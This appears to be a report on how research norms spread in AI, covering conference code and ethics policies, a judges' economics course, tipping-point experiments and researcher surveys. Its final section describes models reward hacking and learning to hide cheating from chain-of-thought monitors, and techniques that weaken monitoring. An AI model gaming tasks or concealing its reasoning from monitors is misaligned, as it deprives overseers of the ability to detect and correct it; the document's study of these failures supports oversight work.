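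The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The policy can't account for all of that rise, because ICML had already reached 67% earlier in 2019. ICML's policy was stronger in one way, since ICML told authors that available code would count in decisions. Researchers may have been moving towards sharing code anyway, or both policies may have worked. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the two explanations.

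Company researchers followed the policy too, although some had objected that their software was proprietary. They often left code out of their first submission, but by the deadline for final versions most industry papers reported having provided it.

Reviewers found the code useful in some cases. In a survey after the review period, they reported 5,298 cases in which a paper came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of these, and it helped them in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, they wished the paper had come with code.

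The checklist had a more mixed reception. Reviewers called the answers useful in only 34% of their responses, and some answers were odd. Researchers said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics in 87% of submissions, yet in 36% they said that error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, didn't apply to their work. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of research. It did change research practice, though, by changing what authors shared.

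### The broader impact statement of 2020

A year later, NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. Supporters hoped this would change research as well as improve papers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) suggests that researchers who had to think about harms might look for ways to prevent them, or even change the direction of their work.

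*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words, and nearly one in five statements had 60 words or fewer. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable", which NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. Among papers classed as theory, 25% opted out.

Authors probably didn't put much thought into most of these statements. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on theirs, and just under half had spent less than one. The statements also tended to emphasize positive effects. On average, they used words related to "positive" 4.6 times and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. That is a crude measure, but a close reading of 300 statements, which Ashurst and colleagues also cite, found that some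 authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any.

Some authors did take the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. In the survey, 16% of respondents had sought outside help.

The requirement lasted one year. The 2021 chairs replaced the separate statement with a longer checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over how to discuss it. The checklist asked whether the paper discussed possible negative effects, but authors no longer had to include that discussion.

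*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found that only 32.9% of the 2021 papers still discussed societal impact. Space may explain part of the fall, because the discussion now counted towards the page limit unless authors put it in an appendix. But if writing about harms had become a norm in 2020, far more than a third of the 2021 papers would probably have included it.

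Liu and colleagues also read 231 of the 2021 statements closely. In 11%, the researchers proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in 2.2% they had taken steps to reduce it. If the sample is representative, that comes to about 17 papers out of more than 2,300.

### What ethics review did to flagged papers

Ethics review had a large effect on very few papers in its first year. Thirteen papers received ethics reviews in 2020. According to the chairs, quoted in the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), ethical considerations led to four rejections and seven conditional acceptances. Some authors had to rewrite their impact statements, and others had to remove a problematic dataset.

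NeurIPS expanded its ethics review process in 2021 and made it gentler. The chairs wanted it to prompt reflection rather than police researchers. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues. The chairs accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, all of which the authors met, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

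Which papers got flagged depended heavily on who reviewed them. In an experiment, two committees separately reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22. They agreed on only three. Chance alone would have produced less than one match, so the flags weren't random, but a paper with a real ethical problem could easily go unflagged. Ordinary reviewing is noisy too. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) estimates from the same experiment that about half the accepted papers would change if NeurIPS repeated the process.

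The best test of whether flags change research comes from ICLR, which publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They traced 446 of them to later public versions and compared the two versions by hand:

| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
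|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some of the 76 papers improved when their authors removed identifying details, obtained consent or added safety tests. But authors often promised changes while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the changes after a rejection. The next conference's reviewers usually don't know about the earlier flag, so Nishi and colleagues recommend requiring authors to disclose it confidentially.

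The 17% could be too low, because the study couldn't include people who abandoned a project after a flag and left out accepted papers, whose authors might have to make changes before publication. Some flags also didn't warrant changes. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no ethical issue in about a third of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews. But a few of the 76 might have changed for unrelated reasons. Even with a generous correction, the figure would still mean that most flagged research changed little.

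### The rules in 2026

The three conferences have since settled on different requirements. NeurIPS authors must follow a code of ethics. Under the code, researchers should consider foreseeable ways in which their technology could injure or kill people, and may not do work whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. Models with a high risk of misuse or dual use (use for harmful as well as beneficial purposes) should come with safeguards, such as conditions on who can use them. Authors can lose their publication over serious violations. But NeurIPS's *Call for Ethics Reviewers* (2026) describes the ethics review process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and rejections as rare.

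ICML still requires an impact statement, but its 2026 call for papers supplies two sentences that authors may copy word for word if their paper has no unusual implications. They end with the statement that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This makes the requirement close to a formality, although authors who paste the text take a small risk, since ethics reviewers will see it if someone flags the paper.

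An ethics statement is optional at ICLR. But its author guidelines for 2027 require authors to state how they used AI, and limit each person to 20 papers because growth in submissions has begun to strain reviewing.

Conference submissions have grown much faster than the supply of good reviewers, according to Su and Su in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. This strain makes any new rule harder to apply. NeurIPS received 6,743 submissions in 2019 and about 13,300 in 2023, judging by the number and percentage of flagged papers in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*. Ethics flags at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

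Many reviewers now get help from AI, but the extent is uncertain. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that one detector of AI-written text flagged 35.5% of a large set of ICML 2025 reviews, while another flagged 16.6%. If a reviewer pastes a paper into a chatbot and submits the result, the author may still feel pressure to comply with a rule, but no colleague has really approved or disapproved of anything.

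In 2026, ICML tried to control reviewers' use of language models with two policies, set out in its *LLM Policy*. One banned language models except for incidental uses such as grammar checking, and the other allowed some help from them. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 of their authors had broken the ban while reviewing other papers.

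ICML also tested the policies in a randomised experiment. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that a detector classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. The ban changed behaviour, but presumably by less than ICML had hoped. Some of the other 47.8% may have involved only permitted help. Reviewers also wrote their reviews before anyone had seen the 497 rejections, and might be more careful next time.

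Conferences can enforce a rule when they want to. ICML rejected hundreds of papers because of how their authors wrote reviews, while NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021.

### Why some rules take hold

A third case helps explain the difference between the code policy and the impact statement. Since EMNLP 2022, ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology, have required a limitations section in every accepted paper. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen et al., 2026) analysed 16,067 of these sections.

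| Rule | Effect on papers | What happened to the content |
|---|---|---|
| Code expected, NeurIPS 2019 | Share with code rose from under 50% to 74.4% | Reviewers and readers could inspect the code |
| Impact statement required, NeurIPS 2020 | About 90% attempted one; 32.9% once it became optional | Mostly short, with more about benefits than harms |
| Limitations section required, EMNLP 2022 | Share with a section rose from under 10% to 97.8% | More kinds of limitation, in about 140–150 words |

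The limitations rule shows how quickly a conference can change the form of a paper. Few authors included a limitations section before the rule, but by 2025 every EMNLP paper had one. The average number of different limitations per section has also grown, from between one and two in 2020 to about three.

It's less clear that authors now disclose the problems that matter. The most common limitation by far is that the study covered only certain models, languages or data, which is true of almost any study and not embarrassing to admit. Authors also tend to follow a limitation with plans for future work, or precede it with a reminder of their good results. The limitations sections of 90 papers from 2025 didn't explicitly state any limitation. Thaeprasit and colleagues studied only what authors disclosed, so they can't tell how many serious failures went unmentioned.

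How researchers respond to a review rule seems to depend a lot on the work and risk involved in following it. Researchers who run an experiment have already written the code, so releasing it takes some tidying up, although a company can lose more if competitors benefit. A bland impact statement takes even less work. A good one requires knowledge that many machine learning researchers lack, and a frank one may attract an ethics flag, so researchers have good reason to write a bland one.

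The effect of a rule also depends on whether reviewers can check compliance. A reviewer can open a link and see whether it contains code, but can't easily tell whether a forecast of social harm is honest. Even for code, the check was imperfect. About 40% of authors said they had supplied it with their first submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers.

Code also directly helps a paper's readers, whereas few researchers need another paper's impact statement to do their own work. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 255 papers in which 85% of results held up when the original authors helped, against 4% when they didn't respond. Authors may have been more willing to help if they trusted their results, but having the code is still useful when a paper describes its system vaguely.

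Many researchers already supported sharing code, which ICML encouraged and leading scientific journals expected. But the impact statement divided people from the start, and authors disagreed about its purpose. Some discussed only benefits, while others wrote about effects on their own technical field.

Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, but they suggest what would happen to a rule that authors must report failed experiments. Following it would take little effort, and readers could avoid repeating those experiments. NeurIPS already accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, so the rule would have some support. Compliance would be hard to check, because a reviewer can't see a failure that the authors left out. Requiring an automatic log of every training run would help, but companies would probably resist releasing one.

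### From papers to frontier models

Frontier AI companies can avoid these rules by not submitting their work, since they don't need a conference's approval to release a model. They usually describe new models in their own documents, including safety reports published with the models, and keep many details of training secret.

Peer review still reaches some staff at AI companies. In 2020, 6% of NeurIPS papers came entirely from industry, and another 32% had authors from both industry and universities. Google contributed to 13%. These figures are weak evidence about frontier companies today, which have become more secretive as their models have grown more valuable.

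Even when a company submits its most important work, the review comes late. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 when it wrote its unusually long impact statement. The statement could help people use the model more carefully, but it came too late to affect how OpenAI trained it. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) makes this criticism of conference rules in general, and proposes reviewing projects at the start, before researchers commit to particular data and methods. Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review ethical questions before authors submit a full paper.

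The usual reply is that reviewing changes researchers' standards as well as the papers under review. A researcher who has spent years asking for error bars, code and an honest account of limitations may expect the same from colleagues at a company, even if none of their work will be published. These standards would reach companies quickly, because many people with authority over AI systems have written and reviewed conference papers.

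Some of the people who run conference review also work at technology companies. The two chairs of ethics review at NeurIPS in 2026 work at Microsoft Research and Intel, and several people who ran the 2019 programme worked at Facebook, Google, Yahoo or Apple. Pineau and colleagues also report that many laboratories were changing their practices to make their results easier to reproduce, though they give no figures. None of this shows that a conference rule has changed how a company trains or tests a model. Showing that would require comparing what researchers did at work before and after the rule.

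The interviews by Nishi and colleagues suggest the opposite. One author described peer review as "really about an editorial process", and another said it was mostly a way to filter papers. Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to talk, so these views may not be typical. But researchers who see a rule as a hurdle to publication have little reason to follow it when they aren't publishing.

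Companies are probably most likely to keep the research habits that help them do their own work. Error bars can stop a team from choosing the worse of two models because of a lucky result, even if it never publishes the comparison. An impact statement doesn't help the team in that way, so managers would need another reason to want it.

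## Can experienced researchers change, or must a new generation replace them?

Experienced professionals can change how they make decisions within about a year, in one case after two weeks of teaching. If the people who already run AI development can change that quickly, changing a norm doesn't require waiting for students to finish degrees, find jobs and get promoted, which accounts for most of the delay before courses have an effect. But the best evidence comes from judges, who had almost nothing to lose by adopting new ideas.

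### Planck's claim and its test

Max Planck thought scientists rarely change their minds. He wrote in his autobiography that a new idea wins once its opponents have died and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it", a view often paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time". If norms spread only like this, education would be the main way to change them, and on short timelines it would nearly always be too late.

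Studies of famous scientific revolutions give little support to Planck's view that a new generation must replace the old one. Age made only a small difference to how quickly scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution, and older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. But revolutions may be a poor test of how research norms change, because scientists have a lot to lose by resisting such a successful theory. They can more easily neglect a norm about reporting failed experiments when they have other priorities.

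Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at ordinary research instead. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using an algorithm that compares the content of papers, they found 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published. They compared these subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

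After a star scientist's death, papers in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase kept growing and made up for the decline within five years. The new papers were also unusually influential. The number of papers in the most-cited 1% by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by about 38%.

Most of this growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They studied its main questions, but drew on newer research and mostly didn't cite the star. Many already had careers in other scientific fields, so even here, progress didn't have to wait for a new generation of students.

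The stars don't seem to have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In support of this, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars but only about 4% in those of the less cited ones, and the smaller rise could easily be chance.

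The stars' allies may have had more direct control. In the most eminent stars' fields, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where few of the star's former co-authors sat on grant panels. Where more did, there was no sign of a rise, but that estimate is very imprecise.

The study did not measure what anyone believed. The stars may have been open to new ideas that outsiders never dared to bring them. The findings are therefore at least as relevant to who feels able to enter a field as to whether old scientists are stubborn. In an AI company, many people might already favour investigating odd results before scaling up a model, but say nothing because a famous colleague thinks it wastes time. If that colleague left or changed their mind, the norm could spread much faster than staff are replaced.

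Change is less likely to come through departures in frontier AI than in the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over when research depends on expensive equipment, though they leave open whether their results apply to companies. An outsider with a good idea about protein folding can write a paper, but one with a good idea about training frontier models needs a frontier company's computing power.

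### A two-week course for judges

The strongest evidence for quick change among senior people comes from the American courts. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges gave sitting judges an intensive two-week economics course. Conservative foundations and large companies provided much of the money. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel, let judges bring their families, and hired eminent lecturers such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

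Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, examined what these judges did afterwards, using about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences. They had to separate the effect of the course from the views of people who would choose to spend a fortnight studying economics. They did this in three ways:

1. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, so lasting differences between judges didn't matter.
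2. They compared judges with colleagues on the same court who took the course in a different year. They left out judges who never attended, whose decisions had differed from the start.
3. They relied on the courts' practice of assigning cases more or less at random, which gives judges on the same court a similar mix of cases.

The organisers also admitted judges in the order they applied. For about a decade there were more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

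| Decision | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Use of economic language in written opinions | Up by 0.3 standard deviations |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up by 16–17 percentage points |
| Sending a convicted defendant to prison | Up by 6 percentage points |

Judges' language and sentencing both shifted soon after they attended. The rise in prison sentences was weaker for drug crimes, which fits the lectures, where Friedman argued for legalising drugs.

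It's less clear how long the changes lasted. The effect on language faded in the long run, perhaps because economic ideas were becoming common among all judges. The effect on votes against agencies was more stable, but the method isn't good at measuring lasting effects, because the judges in the comparison group also took the course at some point. The two groups therefore eventually converge whether or not the effect lasts.

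The result for agencies has another weakness. In some versions of the analysis, judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended the course, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. In several other versions, this pattern disappears but the effect of the course remains. The course therefore probably did change votes, though the true effect could be smaller than 16 points.

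Even the most cautious estimate implies that the course changed about 9% of the votes it could have changed. That estimate uses a smaller set of economic cases that experts had classified by hand as liberal or conservative. Ash and colleagues compare the 9% with the effect of Fox News on Republican voting, which other economists have estimated at 11.6%.

### Could a course like this work in AI?

Ash and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the subject. Economics gave judges a general method that they could apply to almost any case, and one appeal judge wrote that it "helped to provide a principled basis for deciding close cases". The teachers were academics with reputations to protect, and judges would have seen through a course that simply told them to rule for business. The organisers also kept sending judges reading material and invitations to further events, so the two-week course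 may not account for the whole effect.

An AI version would need to teach something equally useful. A course on how to tell whether a safety test measures what it is meant to would probably suit experienced engineers better than one on their duties to humanity. It would help with a problem they already have, and it could make careless testing look unprofessional.

The more serious problem with comparing AI researchers to judges is that judges are unusually free to act on a new idea. They hold their posts for life, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of appeal court decisions. No judge loses money by ruling against an environmental agency. District judges appointed by Republican presidents even seem to have had a better chance of promotion after attending the course. By contrast, a research lead at a frontier AI company who wants another month of testing may have to persuade a manager,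 a product team and a chief executive who is watching a competitor.

Evidence from other professions is mixed. The Chicago training changed the conduct of serving police officers, but the finance exam had little or no effect on advisers with several years in the industry.

A course for senior AI staff could still take effect very quickly by the standards of education. Suppose preparing it and recruiting the first participants takes three to six months, and the effects appear within a year, as they did for judges. The lag for those participants would be roughly 0.5 to 1.5 years, compared with at least five for the first graduates of a new master's course. This is a guess, and it assumes that busy people would attend.

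Reaching a whole profession takes much longer. The Manne Institute needed 14 years to reach 40% of the about 860 federal judges because it ran its course only once or twice a year. An AI course could run every month, but its organisers would soon run out of researchers eager to attend.

The organisers might hope that the first participants would persuade their colleagues. An early draft of the judges study, by Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017), reported that judges picked up economic language from colleagues who had taken the course. The later version found little evidence of this, even though appeal judges decide cases in panels of three. So changing the minds of some senior people doesn't guarantee that their colleagues will change theirs.

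### When a minority can change everyone else

People follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it. An engineer who reports every failed experiment looks careless if nobody else does, but hiding failures looks dishonest once everyone reports them. A norm like this can last for years and then change suddenly at a tipping point, when enough people expect it to change.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, created social conventions in an online game. They divided 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the game paired group members at random, showed both the same picture of a face, and asked them to name it. Players earned money if they typed the same name as their partner and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice, but every group soon settled on a single name.

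Centola and colleagues then planted players who always used a different name. In five groups, these committed players made up less than 25% of the total. They won a few converts, but most converts went back to the old name, and by the end only 6% of ordinary players were using the new one. In the other five groups, committed players made up 25% to 31%, and most ordinary players switched in every group. In one pair of groups, one more committed player made the difference between failure and success.

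A quarter of a group can win over the other three-quarters, even though the majority do better by sticking together. In Centola and colleagues' model, people choose the name that would have worked best in their last 12 or so rounds. Suppose that a quarter of the group always uses the new name and everyone else still uses the old one. By chance, about one ordinary player in 70 will have met the new name in at least seven of the last 12 rounds, and will switch. Each switch makes the next a little more likely, so the change can spread. If the minority is only 15% of the group, only about one ordinary player in 1,500 will switch, and those few soon meet enough people using the old name to switch back.

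Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold depends on this setting. Earlier estimates from theory and observation ranged from 10% to 40%. In the model, the threshold rises when people have longer memories, but it stays well below half.

The game leaves out the cost of following a norm. One name for a face is as good as another, so players cared only about matching. Safety norms often cost something even when everybody follows them. A simple extension of the game shows why this matters. Let *a* be what someone gains by doing the same as a colleague, *p* the chance that the colleague follows the new norm, and *k* the extra cost of following it. It then pays to follow the norm if:

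a × p − k > a × (1 − p), which means p > 1/2 + k/(2a)

If following a norm has no downside, people follow it when they expect more than half of their colleagues to. If the downside is half as large as the benefit of fitting in, they need to expect more than 75% to follow it. If the downside is as large as that benefit, only people committed to the norm will ever follow it.

If switching names in the naming game cost half the reward for a match, players would switch only after meeting the new name in at least ten of their last 12 rounds. With a committed minority of 25%, about one player in 27,000 would reach that threshold, compared with one in 70 who would switch if it cost nothing. The minority would have to be nearly half the group to bring the rate back to one in 70. This rough calculation suggests that a burdensome norm needs far more than a quarter of the staff behind it.

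Centola and colleagues found a more hopeful result. When they gave the people in their model a bias towards the old convention, the committed minority had to be only slightly larger. Both results can be right, because a mild attachment to old habits is a much smaller obstacle than a delayed product launch.

Real workplaces differ from the game in other ways. Players could see at once which name their partner had used, but researchers can't see a failed experiment that a colleague leaves out. The committed players never got tired, changed jobs or worried about promotion. All players had the same influence, but in a company one senior person who visibly follows a norm may influence colleagues more than 20 juniors who do.

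Norms that take little effort and are easy to observe are therefore the most likely to spread quickly once a minority adopts them. If a quarter of research teams began every internal report with a list of failed runs, others might copy them within months, because the list takes little time to write and readers would start to notice when it was missing. A norm of postponing a release until the tests are finished would be much harder to spread this way.

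### What AI researchers think about safety

If a committed quarter were enough to change AI research, it might seem that safety had already won. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences how much society should prioritise safety research. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, give the share who wanted it to have more priority than it had at the time:

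| Year of survey | Answers to this question | Wanted more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

The rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be chance, although with samples this small the true increase could be anywhere from about 10 to 28 percentage points. It's harder to tell whether anyone changed their mind, because each survey questioned people who had recently published rather than following the same individuals, and AI research grew enormously in those six years.

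Replacement alone could explain the rise from 49% to 68% in the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety. Suppose three-quarters of the 2022 respondents had entered the field since 2016, and nobody already in it changed their view. The share would still reach 68% if 74% of the newcomers wanted more priority for safety. But if only a quarter were newcomers, the share couldn't have passed 62% even if all of them wanted it, so some researchers already in the field must have changed their minds. Following the same people over time would show which happened.

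The 2023 survey's change of sample is less of a worry. It covered six publication venues instead of two, but people who had published at the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's. About 15% of those invited took part, compared with 17% in 2022. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that people with unusual views were more likely to respond and found no bias large enough to matter much.

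The 14 months between the last two surveys are more revealing because new researchers had less time to enter the field. In that period, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and thousands of people signed public letters about the dangers of AI. The share of respondents who wanted safety research to get more priority rose by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Yet researchers' forecasts changed a great deal over the same 14 months. In 2022, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date was 2047, a shift of 13 years, compared with only one year between 2016 and 2022. Many experienced researchers had probably changed their minds about how fast AI was advancing, without becoming much more likely to think safety research deserved more attention. One reason may be that most already thought it did.

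The surveys also offer some evidence against Planck's principle. Senior and junior researchers gave similar probabilities that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If senior researchers are about as worried as junior ones, their retirement won't make the field more worried.

However, researchers can want society to do more safety research without changing their own work. Grace and colleagues also described to respondents the problem that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

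Support is also much weaker for norms that would slow AI down. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of researchers chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. Researchers can also worry about a problem and still be sceptical of other people's worries. More than half thought that concern about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

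Many of these opinions are probably not held very firmly, since only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than humans. Answers also depend on the question. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% of AI researchers in another survey named threats to humanity's existence.

So the 70% who want more safety research are unlike the committed minority in the naming game, who kept using the new name even when it failed. Like the landlords who underestimated each other's tolerance, they may also not realize that most of their field shares their view, and could be keeping quiet about it as a result. Telling them about the survey would be a very easy way to correct that. It could help with norms that take little effort to follow, but would help much less with norms that put a team behind schedule.

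The surveys are also getting old. AI Impacts published a new analysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024, but researchers gave those answers before AI could do much of their job. Opinions may have changed a lot since then, in either direction.

A newer survey still wouldn't show whether researchers had changed what they do. Ash and colleagues could answer that question for judges because courts publish their decisions, so they could compare the same judge's rulings before and after the course. AI companies have similar records, such as which odd results a team investigated before training a larger model, but they rarely let outsiders see them.

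## How fast do norms act inside the companies that build frontier AI?

If senior researchers at an AI company already hold a norm, it can shape the company's model training within months. The norm can also weaken very quickly if the company finds a more profitable way to build a model or fires the people who defend the norm.

A norm typically becomes practice inside a company in four steps: researchers agree on it, somebody writes it down, managers adopt it, and the company changes how it trains or releases its models. In the best-documented case, the company seems to have changed how it trained or released its models before the other three steps happened.

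### Why researchers want to leave models' reasoning alone

Most leading AI models work through a hard problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it, or have another AI system read it and flag suspicious plans. Models that cheat on a task often write that they are doing so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model writing "Let's hack" before cheating.

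They also explain why today's models have to write things down to solve hard problems. Each time a model produces a word, information passes through its layers from first to last. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only as text. A short calculation fits into one pass, but a long plan doesn't, so parts of it have to appear in the text. Models learn from human writing and tend to use words as humans do, but people still can't be certain they understand that text.

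If developers penalise a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published an experiment in which they penalised a model whenever a second model found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to hide the intention while still cheating. Many researchers concluded that companies shouldn't penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning.

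### From a position paper to company documents

Korbak and colleagues published their paper four months later. It had 41 authors, 22 of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Several were already senior, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its research chief Mark Chen and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They signed as individuals, so the paper didn't commit their employers to anything.

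The paper is more cautious than the norm people now associate with it. It warns that direct pressure on written reasoning could make that reasoning less honest, but allows that some pressure might make models safer. A developer might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in return for a much better-behaved model. The paper's firm requests are that developers work out how to test monitorability (how well a reader can catch misbehaviour from the written reasoning), publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train or release.

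Measures followed quickly. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed two: legibility, which is roughly whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is roughly whether the reasoning includes the steps that lead to the answer. Any capable language model can score both, given the right instructions. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the request to publish results has gained some official force in Europe, where the EU's code of practice turns it into a report to the EU's AI Office.

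Testing still lags behind release. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its plans. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Google's accident

In October 2026, Google published evidence from a small training run in which it had broken the norm by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model. Anca Dragan was also an author of the 2025 position paper.

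Cheng quotes Google's safety report, which found that words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the run. But features of its solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% fairly measures the increase in cheating, every 100 cases at the start became 126 by the end, and unmentioned cases rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who checked only the model's language would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

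In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although this conclusion is based on comparing two small runs.

The accident also shows that people can agree with a norm and still break it. Google's staff presumably didn't want to train the model this way, but their software did it anyway. Korbak and colleagues describe subtler ways this could happen. For example, the same parts of a model produce both its reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. An automatic check that stops the scoring software from reading the reasoning would probably prevent more accidents like Google's than further teaching about why they matter.

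### Did the paper cause the practice?

Leading companies seem to have followed much of the norm before the paper came out. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it explained that it could not train the model's chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users, because the reasoning might then no longer show what the model was thinking. Korbak and colleagues describe written reasoning as "not directly supervised" in the usual kind of training, and they present this as existing practice at the companies.

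| Date | Event | Months from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI explains why it leaves o1's reasoning alone | −10 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI researchers show that penalties can teach a model to hide cheating | −4 |
| July 2025 | Position paper by researchers from several companies | 0 |
| October 2025 | First proposed measures of legibility and coverage | 3 |
| October 2026 | Google publishes the results of its accidental penalty | 15 |

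The practice wasn't universal. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language. This reward makes the reasoning easier to read, but it's still direct pressure on what the model writes.

The paper may nevertheless have strengthened the norm by making it public. A researcher at Anthropic who wanted to leave models' reasoning alone could now see from the paper's list of names that senior people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar concerns. The landlords who underestimated each other's tolerance had no such list. Critics could also cite the paper when a company seemed to be moving away from the norm.

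Measuring how much difference this made would require comparing companies' training rules before and after July 2025, including at companies whose staff hadn't signed, but companies don't publish those rules in enough detail. The best guess is that the paper mostly recorded an existing training practice and added pressure to measure and report the effects. Fifteen months is therefore a rough upper limit on how long Google took to report something useful, but it is little evidence of how long the practice took to spread. The practice could spread very fast because some of the people who ran the training already believed in it.

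The three researchers who started the paper also show how quickly experienced people can join a frontier AI company. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation. By autumn 2026, all three had worked at OpenAI, two of them on chain-of-thought monitorability.

### When following the norm costs performance

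On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with a technique that made its reasoning harder to monitor. The technique, called recurrent depth, lets a model think more before it has to write anything down. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that it appeals commercially because a company can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

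Pachocki replied almost immediately that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring. As evidence, he said Astra's depth, meaning how much computation it can do in one step, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, from 2023, couldn't do much in one step, so Hashim infers that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

Other researchers worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. He didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but feared that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence until monitoring stopped working.

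Some monitorability seems to have been lost already. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention that Korbak had worked on finding the root cause of a drop in monitorability in "Astra-class models". They don't give the cause in their account of his work.

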